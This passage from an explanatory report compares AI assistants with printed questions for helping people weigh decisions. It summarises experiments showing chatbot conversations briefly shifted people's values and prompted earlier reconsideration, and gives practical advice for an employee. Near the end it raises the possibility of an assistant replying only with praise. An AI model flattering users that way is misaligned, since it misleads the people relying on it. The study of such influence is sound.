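Compared with the fixed passage, the conversations raised scores by 0.31 to 0.43 points (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Someone who started with an average of 4.2 for personal values and 4.5 for social ones, a score of −0.3 and close to typical, would go from favouring social values to weighting both about equally. The change came mainly from values to do with success and status, and it had disappeared after the next dilemma.

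Participants' advice also shared more words with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. They had absorbed some of what they read, but their advice did not become detectably more similar to each other's.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The fixed passage only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the assistants could add new ones. People who had a conversation also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on that part of the study. Rahman and colleagues didn't score what people recommended, so the shift in values may not have changed the advice people gave. But even a temporary shift could matter if someone makes a lasting decision before it fades, as the employee might if they settle the recommendation straight after a chat.

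Li and colleagues' experiment gives a more reassuring picture:

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Average change by the end (seven-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot led more people to reconsider before the discussion, but after it, people in all three conditions had changed their minds by similar amounts and in similar directions. This suggests that the chatbot mainly made the change happen sooner. However, by the end everyone had also heard from two other people, which could have diluted the chatbot's influence, and someone working alone with an assistant wouldn't hear those other views.

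Fixed questions can steer people too. "What will shopkeepers lose?" directs attention differently from "Who will gain?" But the employee's colleagues can read a list in advance and object to its wording, whereas each conversation with an assistant is different.

### When is an assistant worth the extra trouble?

For routine checks, the evidence gives little reason to pay for an assistant or accept its risks. A checklist can include the questions that apply to every study, and no experiment here shows that presenting them through a chatbot works better.

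The case for an assistant is stronger when the useful question depends on the person's own argument. Students in Fang and colleagues' study benefited from specific criticism, and Li and colleagues' chatbot had the clearest effect on people who were about to meet disagreement. Someone preparing to defend a recommendation before a divided council is in a similar position. But Li and colleagues' chatbot had a modest advantage over written questions, and they had designed it to be neutral. They caution that the result doesn't apply to ordinary assistants, whose main purpose is to answer questions.

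Fading, or gradually reducing help, remains a theoretical advantage of an AI assistant because none of these experiments compared it with keeping the help constant. The apprentices lost their pharmacist all at once. People can also gradually rely less on a printed list by trying to recall the questions before they look.

The employee could combine the two by answering the printed questions first, then giving the assistant those answers and asking it for one question about the weakest answer. The employee should tell the assistant not to answer its own question, and should look for the answer in the documents. If the assistant replies only with praise, the employee has lost a minute and can still use the printed questions.
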